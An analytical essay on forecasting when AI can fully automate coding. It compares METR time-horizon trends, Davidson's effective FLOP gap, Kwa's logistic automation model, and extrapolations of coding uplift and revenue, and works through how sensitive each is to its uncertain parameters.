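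The time a task takes humans is an imperfect measure of how hard it is for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They found that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time over most of the range but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. Extending the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but their result means that a faster or slower stretch of the trend may not reflect a change in the pace of AI progress.

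The human times are also uncertain. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable timings and used an expert's estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in human times through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could make all the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. That is 1.2 doublings, or about five months of progress if horizons double every four months. The doubling time itself might be biased if METR used more skilled people to time the harder tasks, but this can't be tested with the public data.

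### From horizons to the Automated Coder

METR plots horizons against release dates. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland says that the AI Futures Project, where he is a forecaster, instead plots them against the logarithm of effective compute because it expects the growth of compute to change. The two axes are not entirely independent, however, because the AI Futures Model uses time horizons to estimate how efficient software has become, as Kwa's note for METR points out.

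The shape of the curve depends on whether each doubling of the horizon takes less effective compute than the one before. Suppose the next doubling takes d OOM, and each later one takes r times as much as its predecessor. Then n doublings take

d × (1 − r^n)/(1 − r)

If the next doubling of the time horizon takes d orders of magnitude (OOM) of effective compute, and each later doubling takes r times as many as the one before, then n doublings take d(1 − rⁿ)/(1 − r) OOM, or n × d if r = 1. If the best model has a horizon of H₀ and an Automated Coder needs H*, then n is log₂(H*/H₀), and the formula gives the distance to the threshold. When r is below 1, the total never exceeds d/(1 − r), so the horizon becomes infinite at a finite level of effective compute.

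Kwa calls r the "doubling difficulty growth factor" and reports that changing it alone can move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The formula helps explain this large effect. Getting from a horizon of 16 hours to one of 125 working years takes 14 doublings. With r = 0.9, these doublings require as much effective compute as 7.7 doublings at the current rate, and with r = 1.1, as much as 28. Slower compute growth in the 2030s would further increase the time needed to reach the larger figure.

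Lifland gives 90% of the weight to values of r below 1. The main argument is that AI will eventually be better than the best humans at tasks of every length, which would make its horizon infinite. An exponential curve never reaches infinity, so growth has to become faster than exponential at some point.

Daniel Filan, the interviewer, pointed out a difficulty with the definition, since METR's human times come only from successful attempts. If one person in 10,000 can do a task in an hour and an AI manages it 30% of the time, the task counts against the AI's one-hour horizon, even though the AI is far better at it than people in general. Whether superhuman AI would have an infinite horizon therefore depends on which tasks METR includes and how it handles human failures. Lifland prefers a definition in which the human always finishes eventually.

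Lifland also argues that the same proportional increase in task length requires fewer new skills when tasks are already long. Going from one-minute to five-minute tasks takes many separate skills, but someone who can carry out a 100-year project already knows how to plan and correct mistakes, and needs to learn little more for a 500-year project.

Neither argument gives a value for r. In the forecast published with the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, Lifland used 0.9 because it seemed roughly reasonable. For the later model, he estimated how hard various jumps in horizon would be, without looking at what his estimates implied for r, and then chose the value that best fit those estimates. He also gave past data a little weight, because he would expect growth to accelerate eventually whatever the past trend.

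His theory predicts that the curve of success against task length should become flatter as models get better at long tasks in particular, and METR could check this early. Lifland said this did not seem to be happening yet. Nguyen and Fithian's results are consistent with that, since a version of METR's model with the same slope b for every AI predicted unseen results better than a version with separate slopes on 11 of 12 measures. This is weak evidence against acceleration in the near future and little evidence about horizons of several years.

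### Three curves through the same horizons

An invented example shows how little past horizons reveal about r. Let effective compute grow by 1 OOM a year, and suppose that horizons have risen from 15 minutes to 16 hours in two years. That is six doublings. An exponential curve with a doubling every four months fits, but so does an accelerating curve with r = 0.92 and a decelerating one with r = 1.08:

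| | Decelerating | Exponential | Accelerating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon two years ago | 15 minutes | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Horizon one year ago | 2.5 hours | 2 hours | 1.5 hours |
| Horizon today | 16 hours | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| Horizon in one year | 74 hours | 128 hours | 418 hours |
| Years until one working month | 1.6 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Years until one working year | 3.8 | 2.3 | 1.4 |
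| Years until 125 working years | 10.4 | 4.6 | 2.1 |
| Years until an infinite horizon | never | never | 3.1 |

Over the past two years, neither of the other curves differs from the exponential by more than a factor of about 1.3. METR (2026) puts the error in a single model's horizon at about a factor of two in each direction, though comparisons between models are somewhat more precise because the models share some of that error. Yet the curves reach a horizon of 125 years at dates more than eight years apart. Effective compute grows by 1 OOM a year, so the corresponding thresholds differ by more than 8 OOM.

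A forecaster could soon learn about the shape, unlike the end level. After one more year, the horizon on the accelerating curve would be more than three times as long as on the exponential one. A few good measurements would then favour one curve over the other, provided METR had tasks long enough to measure such horizons.

The real data are just as ambiguous. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four curve shapes to METR's results over calendar time, and all four describe the past about equally well. The dates below are averages for the 50% horizon. The post associates a horizon of 125 years with the Automated Coder.

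| Growth of ability | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Linear (exponential horizons) | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Saturating | almost never | almost never |

The post also tried a curve on which the horizon becomes infinite at a particular date. The data barely changed the probability distribution for that date, so the forecast would have depended almost entirely on the forecaster's prior opinion.

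Kwa replied that METR has data going back to 2019 and guessed that a straight line and a slightly accelerating power law would fit the whole period best. When the post's author added the earlier models, the four shapes still fitted about equally well. METR had earlier found that an exponential fitted the data from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a hyperbolic curve, which becomes infinite at a finite date. This is evidence against hyperbolic growth but does not rule out milder acceleration.

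In the AI Futures Project's account of its model, Kokotajlo leans against treating the faster growth in horizons since 2024 as evidence of sustained acceleration. Other benchmarks sped up at the same time, including ones that nobody expects to grow faster than exponentially. Companies had also begun to spend much more on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results, and they cannot keep increasing its share of training compute at the same pace. If that explains the faster growth, the rate should fall back towards its long-run average.

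He calculated that switching to a pure exponential, with his other assumptions unchanged, would push his forecast for the Automated Coder back five years, to 2034. If the horizon also keeps doubling every four months, as it has recently, the forecast becomes 2030.

The choice of success standard has a smaller effect. Kwa compared three estimates of the task length a recent model can complete with 80% reliability: 110 minutes for tasks of typical difficulty for their length, 42 minutes by METR's method, and 5 minutes by the post's calculation for a randomly chosen task. In the post, moving from the most generous definition to the strictest delays the crossing dates by 10 to 20 months.

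### How long a horizon is enough

Kokotajlo asks what horizon an Automated Coder would need: "is a 1 month 80% horizon enough? Or do we need 100 years?" Those horizons are about ten doublings apart. If each doubling takes four months and a third of an OOM of effective compute, the gap is 3.4 OOM.

One reason for the uncertainty is that METR's tasks, unlike most work, come with complete instructions and need no knowledge of a company's existing projects. METR therefore compares its human times to those of a new employee or a freelancer. METR also found that models did much worse when people judged the whole result than when automatic tests scored it. Horizons also vary by kind of work, and were 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software.

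Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared benchmark horizons with data on how AI performs real work at OpenAI and Google. He estimated the benchmark horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that Epoch AI computes from many tests. At 80% success, they were 33 times as long as the horizon on real work at OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one at Google. If a coding AI needs a certain horizon on real work, the required benchmark horizon would be about five doublings longer, which adds 1.7 OOM to the threshold at the same rate. Naam also found that the gap grew between June and October 2026, so a forecaster cannot correct for it by multiplying the requirement by a fixed factor.

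Perhaps no finite horizon on METR's tasks is enough, because an AI could do well-specified tasks of any length and still fail at some part of a programmer's job. An exponential curve would never reach an infinite horizon, but in the accelerating example above, going from 125 years to infinity takes only 1 more OOM. The exact requirement therefore matters much less to forecasters who expect acceleration, but their date depends heavily on r.

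The two unknowns also depend on each other. Kokotajlo noted that if he adopted an exponential curve, he would interpret horizons differently and might also have to change the required horizon. Sensitivity tests shift one input and keep the other fixed, so they may overstate or understate the effect on the date.

Filan suggested that someone with different intuitions could fit the past equally well and predict an infinite time horizon in 2045 instead of 2027. Lifland accepted that this was currently unavoidable. He thought METR's trend was better than anything forecasters had before, but that people still disagreed "wildly" about how capable an automated coder needs to be. Kwa left time horizons out of his own model because of these doubts. If good data existed on how much AI speeds up programmers, Kokotajlo would rather extrapolate that.

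### Where the measurements stop

METR has repeatedly run out of tasks that are hard enough. Most of the tasks behind its original estimates took people eight hours or less. METR (2026) reported in February that an expanded set, Time Horizon 1.1, was already nearly saturated. When METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week,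 and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

A working week is about two doublings short of a working month and nearly 13 short of 125 years. If the latest pace continued unchanged, models would reach one month around the middle of 2027 and 125 years in the second half of 2030. A forecaster who sets the threshold at one month now has to extrapolate only a short way, while one who sets it at 125 years still has to assume the shape of most of the curve.

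Models did worse on the open-ended tasks. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the results useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These failures matter less for the Automated Coder, which only has to write code, than for milestones that include choosing what to research.

Longer tasks are also harder to calibrate. A statistician who works with METR wrote in the discussion of the four-shape analysis that only about 5 of the 30 longest tasks then had human timings. He recalled hearing that, for tasks with both a timing and an expert's estimate, only 60% of the estimates were within a factor of three of the timing. METR typically has about four people attempt each task, so timing a 400-hour task would take four professionals ten weeks each. Kokotajlo feared in 2025 that the cost of longer tasks would make METR mostly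 give up measuring horizons by 2027, just when forecasters would most need to know whether growth was accelerating.

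## Estimating the threshold from automation, coding speed-up and revenue

Forecasters who use time horizons have to guess how long a task an AI must be able to finish before it reaches the milestone. If they instead use the share of relevant work that AI already does, the milestone's definition sets the end level, which is 100% of cognitive tasks for Davidson and 99% of AI research and development for Kwa. They still have to measure the current share and assume how much compute each further increase will take.

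### The effective FLOP gap

*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) defines the effective FLOP gap as the difference in effective compute between AI that can readily perform 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that can perform all of them. Davidson weights each task by what people earned doing it in 2020. His best guess for the gap is 4 orders of magnitude (OOM), and he finds anything from about 1 to 8 plausible. With 2020 algorithms, his central case puts the 20% level at 10^32 FLOP and the threshold for performing all cognitive tasks at 10^36 FLOP.

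The first tasks need an estimate too. With a gap of 4 OOM, the model's code places the start of automation 2 OOM below the 20% level, so getting from 1% to 20% takes about 2 OOM. The full *Takeoff speeds report* calls the extrapolation "pretty hacky". It also lists the evidence behind the gap and gives each kind a weight from 1 to 5:

| Evidence | Gap it suggests (OOM) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Compute needed to train AI that can do every task | sets an upper limit | 5 |
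| How much training compute differs between kinds of task | about 5, possibly 8 | 4 |
| Difficulty of automating only part of a job | smaller than otherwise | 4 |
| What AI could do in 2022 | limits where the gap can start | 3 |
| How fast AI improves with compute at one kind of task | about 5 | 3 |
| Brain size and IQ among humans | 2 to 3 | 3 |
| Brain size and ability among animals | about 3 | 2 |
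| Longer delays before feedback on harder tasks | more than 5 | 2 |

Most of these figures rely heavily on judgement. For differences between tasks, Davidson started from an extrapolation of language models' benchmark scores, in which the first benchmark passed 90% about 4 OOM before the last. He lowered this to 3 OOM because newer training methods get more out of each OOM, then added 2 because paid work varies more than benchmarks do.

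The human estimate uses a correlation between brain volume and IQ, in which a 10% larger brain goes with about 4.5 more IQ points. At that rate, a tenfold larger brain would add about 110 points. A tenfold larger AI model takes roughly a hundred times as much compute to train, so Davidson gets a gap of two orders of magnitude. He considers this too low because it treats intelligence as a single scale. For example, a calculator can multiply seven-digit numbers that a person with an IQ of 45 can't multiply mentally.

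To get a threshold from the gap, a forecaster estimates what share of tasks AI can readily perform now and adds the remaining distance. The largest training runs of 2025 had an effective compute of roughly 10^29 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. Using the shape of Davidson's curve, the threshold would be:

| Share AI can readily perform at 10^29 | Gap of 1 OOM | Gap of 4 OOM | Gap of 8 OOM |
|---|---|---|---|
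| 1% | 10^30.5 | 10^34.9 | 10^40.8 |
| 5% | 10^30.4 | 10^34.4 | 10^39.9 |
| 20% | 10^30 | 10^33 | 10^37 |

Even a perfect measurement of the share of cognitive tasks that AI can now readily automate would leave the threshold uncertain by 7 OOM or more, because the gap is poorly known. The share is also hard to measure. Davidson estimated in 2023 that it was less than 1%, since automating 1% would be worth about $500 billion a year and market estimates for AI were $10 billion to $100 billion.

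Suppose a forecaster now believes the share is 5%. That contradicts Davidson's central case, in which automation only begins at 10^30 FLOP. The forecaster could fit the 5% share equally well by lowering the threshold from 10^36 to 10^34.4 FLOP or by keeping it at 10^36 and widening the gap to 5.2 orders of magnitude.

Davidson faced a similar choice in his simulations. He rejected random draws in which the AI of the time could already have automated more than 1% of the economy or 5% of research and development. He then redrew the other inputs but kept the threshold, because Cotra had already adjusted the threshold's distribution for the limits of existing AI. As a result, the median gap fell from 4 to 3.3 OOM. He also thinks the gap depends on the threshold. His best guess is 2 to 3 OOM if the threshold is 10^30 and 5 to 6 OOM if it is at least 10^38. A forecaster therefore can't use the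 gap as an independent measurement to calculate the threshold.

A wider gap can make the date earlier or later, depending on what the forecaster holds fixed. If the threshold is fixed, a wider gap means AI starts helping with research sooner, which brings full automation forward. In the companion post *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Davidson reports that shortening the transition from 20% to 100% automation by two years delays full automation by about three years. If the share automated today is fixed instead, a wider gap puts the threshold further away.

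Another problem is that the model stretches the whole curve when the gap between the 20% level and the hardest tasks widens. Suppose new evidence shows that the hardest tasks need 10^39 FLOP but leaves the 20% level at 10^32. The gap is then 7 OOM, and automation in the model starts at 10^28.5 FLOP instead of 10^30. But evidence that the hardest tasks need more compute doesn't imply that the easiest ones need less. AI may do well first at tasks with plentiful data and easily checked answers, in which case early automation could be a poor guide to how much compute the other tasks need.

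### Kwa's automation curve

Kwa's model for METR describes automation with two parameters. If f is the share of AI research and development tasks that AI can automate and E is effective compute, then

ln(f/(1 − f)) = v × (ln E − ln E₅₀)

E₅₀, the midpoint, is the effective compute at which AI can automate half the tasks, and v is the steepness. The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds, measured in logits. Plotting f against log E gives an S-shaped logistic curve. Kwa chose this shape because it is simple and matches the intuition that, once most tasks are automated, each additional OOM automates a constant fraction of those that remain. Going from 90% to 99% therefore takes about as many OOMs of effective compute as going from 99% to 99.9%.

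The second equation describes how automation speeds up research:

dS/dt = (L/(1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

S is algorithmic efficiency, L is the number of human researchers, C is compute, and E is C × S. Researchers work only on tasks AI can't do, so when AI automates half of the tasks, each remaining task gets twice as many researchers. The exponents α and ζ determine how much extra labour and compute help, and β determines how quickly further improvements become harder to find.

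Kwa put 1/v between 1.5 and 4.2, which means that going from 50% to 73% takes between 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute. Combined with his starting range of 25% to 50%, this implies the following distances to 99% automation:

| 1/v | 25% automated now | 50% automated now |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 3.7 OOM | 3.0 OOM |
| 2.85 | 7.0 OOM | 5.7 OOM |
| 4.2 | 10.4 OOM | 8.4 OOM |

Changing the steepness shifts the threshold by more than 5 orders of magnitude, while changing the present share shifts it by at most 2. The dates vary less because AI speeds up research before the threshold is reached. In Kwa's sensitivity analysis, the median date reaches 2036 only when 1/v exceeds 3.6. Of the other inputs, only β has a large effect. Kwa wanted to test the model on earlier years but thought this probably wasn't feasible because AI automated so little research before 2025.

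### Kwa's exchange with Lifland

In discussion of the model, Kwa argued that even rough estimates of automation count against very late dates. Suppose AI multiplied researchers' output by 1.6 at the start of 2026. If uplift is 1/(1 − f), this means AI had automated 37.5% of the work. Suppose also that the share was no more than 20% a year earlier. The increase is then at least

ln(0.375/0.625) − ln(0.20/0.80) = −0.51 + 1.39 = 0.88 logits

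At that pace, reaching 95% takes another 3.9 years and 99% another 5.8 years. Slower compute growth would delay these dates, but Kwa thought coding automation should still come before about 2045. He therefore gave less weight to the version of the AI Futures Model that put the Automated Coder in 2049.

The date from this calculation is more certain than the threshold. Kwa equated the year's increase with 45-fold growth in effective compute, which implies a 1/v of 4.3 and puts 99% automation 9.6 OOM away. With the 13-fold growth in his own model, 1/v is 2.9 and the distance is 6.5 OOM. If growth continues at the assumed rate, both versions give the same date, because the estimated distance is proportional to the OOM of growth per year.

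Lifland thought the evidence on present uplift and its trend was too thin to support much tighter estimates than time horizons could provide. He also questioned whether a logistic curve was the right shape, and whether Kwa had the right formula for converting automation into uplift. When he asked where the figure of 1.6 came from, Kwa pointed to the AI Futures Project's website, and Lifland replied that it should have said 1.8. That correction alone changes the answer considerably:

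| Share in early 2025 | Uplift in early 2026 | Share in early 2026 | Years to 99% at the same pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.4 | 29% | 11.7 |
| 20% | 1.6 | 37.5% | 5.8 |
| 20% | 1.8 | 44% | 4.1 |
| 10% | 1.6 | 37.5% | 3.0 |

Kwa agreed that they needed better data, and that his overall view was less certain than the model. He thought the main remaining doubt was whether later automation would be as easy as early automation. If the curve became half as steep above 50%, the 5.8 years would become 11.1, and nobody could have detected the change from measurements made below 50%.

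This objection is stronger than the one about sparse data, because more surveys of current AI wouldn't resolve it. Kwa's argument still makes it hard to defend a very late date while assuming that automation will continue at its present pace. A forecaster who defends one has to expect the remaining work to be much harder or dispute the estimates of recent progress. Both forecasters thought direct measurements of uplift could plausibly become a better guide than time horizons by the end of 2026.

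### Extrapolating coding uplift

The AI Futures Project had been looking for such measurements. In the discussion of *Q1 2026 timelines update* (2026), one of its forecasters said uplift studies would be the most notable alternative to METR's trend if they showed a solid trend. In August, the project added coding uplift and revenue to its model as ways to set the threshold for an Automated Coder.

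Coding uplift, u, is the factor by which AI assistance multiplies software engineers' output. An uplift of 1 means no gain, so the simplest version of the method assumes that u − 1 grows exponentially. If it doubles every d months, the time to the milestone is

T = d × log₂((u* − 1)/(u₀ − 1))

Here u₀ is today's uplift and u* is the uplift at the milestone. Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of 5 months for the gain (uplift minus 1), and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. The gain must therefore grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, which runs from August 2026 to May 2028. If effective compute grows by about 1.2 OOM a year until then, the threshold is roughly 2 OOM above today's level.

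Changing one input at a time gives these results:

| Changed input | New value | Months to the milestone |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 21 |
| Present uplift | 1.04 | 44 |
| Present uplift | 1.2 | 33 |
| Present uplift | 4 | 13 |
| Doubling time | 3.5 months | 15 |
| Doubling time | 10 months | 42 |
| Uplift at the milestone | 10 | 16 |
| Uplift at the milestone | 32 | 25 |
| Uplift at the milestone | 100 | 33 |

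A proportional error in the doubling time matters most because it multiplies the whole wait, whereas doubling the gain required at the milestone adds only five months. Present uplift also has a large effect because estimates of it differ widely. Gains of 0.04 and 3 are more than six doublings apart.

The choice of end level matters less here than for time horizons. Raising the required uplift from 10 to 100 adds about 17 months, whereas the time horizon required for an Automated Coder could be anywhere from a month to a century or more. The AI Futures Project gives the uplift method the most weight mainly for this reason, but also because it expects u − 1 to grow more nearly exponentially with effective compute.

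A reader questioned whether any speed-up could show that a company no longer needed its engineers. If every project still requires a small human contribution, AI could multiply engineers' output by 20 or 100 and still produce nothing without them. In the simple model, the answer is only an assumption. In the full model, the curve for the share of coding tasks automated levels off above 100%, so AI can do all of them at some finite level of capability. That model gives a median uplift of 32 at the milestone. Kokotajlo uses 20 because a company could also give AI some tasks that people do more efficiently.

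The full model fits this curve to present uplift and its growth rate, then uses it to estimate the effective compute at which AI alone could do the coding. Like Kwa's model, it therefore depends on later automation resembling earlier automation. Another forecaster on the project thought AI's poor judgement and poor alignment might become the bottleneck. These problems already reduce measured uplift, but the trend would slow if judgement and alignment improved more slowly than technical skill.

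### Measurements of uplift

Kokotajlo's lower bound of 1.04 comes from an experiment by METR (2026), in which 57 experienced open-source developers submitted more than 800 tasks from 143 software projects. METR randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI, and compared how long the tasks took. An earlier experiment, in the first half of 2025, had found that AI made developers 19% slower. In the new one, which began that August, AI reduced the time by 18% for ten developers from the original study and by 4% for the 47 new recruits. These figures correspond to uplifts of about 1.2 and 1.04. The confidence intervals run from a 38% reduction in time to a 9% increase for the first group, and from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase for the second, so both are consistent with AI having no effect.

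METR thinks the estimates are probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks they didn't want to do without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to record their time. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tried to correct for the missing tasks and developers, using assumptions chosen to favour a high speed-up, and estimated it at about 20%. That is well below Kokotajlo's estimate, though his is for engineers at leading AI companies using later models.

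Surveys give much higher figures. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers about their use of AI between February and April 2026. The median answer was that AI made their work three times as fast, but only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the wording. Workers may use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped, such as building an elaborate dashboard that would take a long time by hand. Counting all the time saved on such tasks overstates the benefit.

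METR also asked one of its questions about value for other years, and the median answers were 1.3 for March 2025, 2 for March 2026 and 2.5 for March 2027. The rise from 1.3 to 2 implies that u − 1 doubled about every seven months. The respondents' forecast for 2027 implies a doubling time of over 20 months, which would extend Kokotajlo's 21 months to more than seven years. The respondents may be bad at forecasting exponential growth, but then it's unclear how much to trust their answers about the past. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded. METR's own staff, who knew how often people overestimate the benefits of AI, reported the smallest gains of any group.

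Kokotajlo bases the growth rate mainly on surveys of Anthropic's staff. Those surveys differed in whom they asked and how Anthropic summarised the answers:

| Model | People surveyed | Reported uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | selected from 30 of the heaviest users of Claude Code | median 1.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | mean 2.52 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | about 130, in a Slack poll | geometric mean 4 |

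The answers for Opus 4.6 ranged from 1.3 to 8, according to the discussion of *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. Redwood found it unclear what Anthropic's staff meant by a fourfold gain. Taken literally, it would be like every technical employee putting in four hours of work for every hour they actually worked.

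An increase in u from 1.25 to 4 in seven months means u − 1 doubled about every two months. The AI Futures Project lengthens this doubling time to 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was unusually capable for its release date. Kokotajlo uses 5 months, partly in deference to colleagues who think growth has been slower.

He argues that overestimation by staff doesn't affect the growth rate much unless it has been getting worse. This is true if they inflate the gain by a constant proportion. But if they instead add a constant 0.2 to the uplift, the true gain grew from 0.05 to 2.8, which is nearly six doublings rather than 3.6. Because the first measurement is so close to no gain, small errors in it have a large effect on the calculated growth rate.

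Kwa (2026) estimated uplift from the amount of code people write. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. If researchers spend half their time coding and AI doesn't help with the rest, a standard economic model gives

researcher uplift = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

The result barely depends on how well extra code can substitute for other research. If it is a poor substitute, researchers shift their time away from coding, so coding must have become about 23 times as fast to produce eight times the code. If it is a good substitute, they spend more time coding, so coding need only have become about four times as fast. The overall gain is between 2.7 and 3.1 in both cases.

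Kwa was less sure that the lines of code were comparable. In METR's early experiment, developers wrote 1.2 to 2.6 times as many lines with AI. Dividing by a central value of 1.8, and assuming that AI helps least with the most important code, lowers the estimated researcher uplift to about 2. He settled on about 2.5. Anthropic had said in April that AI's effect was "well short of" doubling its overall pace of progress, but that pace also depends on compute. Under one proposed formula, multiplying researchers' output by 2.8 multiplies the pace by only 1.8.

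Forecasters need to be clear about which of these quantities they are extrapolating. In Kwa's simplest case, coding itself is eight times as fast. Entering 8 as the present uplift in Kokotajlo's formula would give an Automated Coder in seven months, while entering METR's 1.04 would give one in 44 months.

Epoch AI looked for growth in uplift in OpenAI's public repository for Codex, its coding tool. Three AI models estimated how long each of 7,524 accepted changes would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. Epoch AI then added up the estimated hours for each day's work by 41 core contributors:

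| Quarter | Days' work recorded | At least 12 hours without AI | At least 24 hours without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 (partial) | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| Q3 2025 | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| Q4 2025 | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| Q1 2026 | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| Q2 2026 (partial) | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% |

Nobody can do 24 hours of work in a day without help, so the increase in 2026 is good evidence that AI was saving these engineers more time. The increase doesn't give a value for u, and on three quarters of days the output was still less than 12 hours' worth. Epoch AI treats the estimates as an upper bound on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or built something different. The estimates also varied, and for the typical change the highest of the three AI estimates was 2.5 times the lowest.

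Together, these studies make it hard to believe that uplift at AI companies was still close to 1 in mid-2026. A value around 2 is reasonable. The doubling time is much less certain, because nobody has repeatedly measured the same people with the same method.

### Extrapolating revenue

The AI Futures Project's third method uses revenue from the company that leads in AI models. It relates this revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the combined benchmark score. Revenue has so far grown tenfold for every 15 ECI points:

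log₁₀ R = log₁₀ R₀ + (ECI − ECI₀)/15

R₀ and ECI₀ are the current values of revenue and ECI. The forecaster guesses how much revenue the leading company would have when it first built an Automated Coder, calculates the corresponding ECI, and converts that into effective compute.

The project put the best model's ECI at 161 in August 2026, rising by 15 points a year. If that continued, revenue would grow tenfold a year, as Anthropic's had for several years. The project expects a slowdown and uses a median of 5- to 7-fold annual growth. At those rates, making the required revenue ten times higher delays the milestone by 14 to 17 months.

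Revenue is easier to measure than uplift, but its connection to the milestone is weaker. A company can earn more by using a larger share of its compute to serve customers, or by raising its profit margin on each answer. Customers may take years to adopt a model that is already good enough for their work, so revenue can grow without any improvement in AI. Even if these factors stayed constant, revenue might not keep growing exponentially with ECI. The good fit so far is weak evidence that it will, because any two quantities that have grown steadily over the same few years will appear closely related.

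The revenue level that would indicate an Automated Coder is also uncertain, because a company could earn enormous sums from AI that still needs human programmers, or build an Automated Coder and use it internally before selling it. The AI Futures Project considers the right revenue level less clear than the right uplift.

### Agreement between the three methods

Kokotajlo got nearly the same date for the Automated Coder from time horizons, uplift and revenue, and was struck that the dates agreed "independently". He had guessed the parameters without working out the dates in his head, and took the agreement as some reason to be slightly more confident.

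The methods use different data, so an error in METR's test tasks wouldn't affect Anthropic's revenue, and an exaggerated staff survey wouldn't affect the time horizons. If the three dates had been decades apart, Kokotajlo would have learned that at least one set of his assumptions was wrong.

But he chose the parameters for all three methods, including their end levels, and he already had a view about when the Automated Coder would arrive. Changing one uplift input at a time in the sensitivity table can put the milestone anywhere from 13 to 44 months away. Someone who expects it in about two years could easily find the values that give this answer more plausible, even without doing the calculation. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its forecasters may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. They tried not to look at results while choosing parameters, but Lifland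 saw the simple uplift model's results before setting his uplift parameters.

The full model also uses one forecast of effective compute for all three methods. Each method sets its own threshold, but if compute or algorithms improve more slowly than forecast, all three dates will be too early. Agreement among the dates therefore doesn't test the growth forecast.

The value of the agreement depends on how closely the methods' errors are related. Suppose each date has an error with the same standard deviation, and the correlation between any two errors is ρ. Averaging the three dates multiplies the standard deviation by

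√((1 + 2ρ)/3)

Averaging the three dates reduces the uncertainty by 42% if their errors are independent, but by only 7% if the errors have a correlation of 0.8. Nobody has measured the correlation, but one person's judgement enters every method, so it is probably closer to 0.8 than to zero. Kokotajlo's small increase in confidence is reasonable, but treating the three dates as separate confirmations would not be. A better test would have a different forecaster set the parameters for each method, without knowing the dates the others had reached.

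## Whether a surprising result means faster algorithms or a lower threshold

Researchers infer algorithmic progress by estimating how much compute went into a model and testing what the model can do. When a model does better than expected for its compute, its developer may have found better algorithms, or capability may rise faster with compute than forecasters thought. In the second case, the threshold θ is lower than they thought.

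Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, write the relation as

y = k × ln F + b

Here y is a model's capability score, F is its training compute, k is the steepness of the capability curve, and b measures the quality of the algorithms. F and b have both risen for years, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain in y came from each.

### Two readings of the same trend

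Suppose capability rises by 15 points a year, 60 points remain before the end level, and physical training compute grows by 0.5 OOM a year. At least two accounts fit these facts:

- **Steep curve.** Algorithms add 0.5 OOM a year, so effective compute grows by 1 OOM a year and each OOM is worth 15 points. The threshold is 60/15 = 4 OOM away.
- **Fast algorithms.** Algorithms add 1 OOM a year, so effective compute grows by 1.5 OOM a year and each OOM is worth 10 points. The threshold is 60/10 = 6 OOM away.

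Both put the milestone 4 years away, since 4/1 = 6/1.5. If each OOM is worth s points and effective compute grows by g OOM a year, the milestone arrives in 60/(s × g) years, and s × g is the observed 15 points a year in both cases. As long as the trends stay steady, a forecaster can extrapolate the date without knowing the threshold.

The accounts give different dates once a trend bends. The table assumes that each change happens now and leaves everything else as it was:

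| Change | Steep curve | Fast algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 years | 4 years |
| Growth in physical compute halves | 5.3 years | 4.8 years |
| Physical compute stops growing | 8 years | 6 years |
| Algorithms stop improving | 8 years | 12 years |

If physical compute stops growing, the forecaster with the nearer threshold has the later date, because that forecaster was relying more on compute.

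Errors in the estimated rate of algorithmic progress and the compute threshold cancel only if the forecaster derives both estimates from the same capability data. Cotra based her threshold on comparisons with the brain, so nothing offset her underestimate of algorithmic progress.

### A model above the trend

Suppose the forecaster accepts the steep-curve account, and the next year's model scores 20 points higher instead of 15. Its physical compute is 0.5 OOM higher, as expected, and 40 points remain.

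Perhaps algorithms improved by 0.83 OOM that year. Each OOM is then still worth 15 points, the threshold is 4 OOM above the starting point, as the forecaster thought, and 2.7 OOM remain. Alternatively, algorithms may have improved by the usual 0.5 OOM, with each OOM worth 20 points. The threshold is then only 3 OOM above the starting point, and 2 OOM remain.

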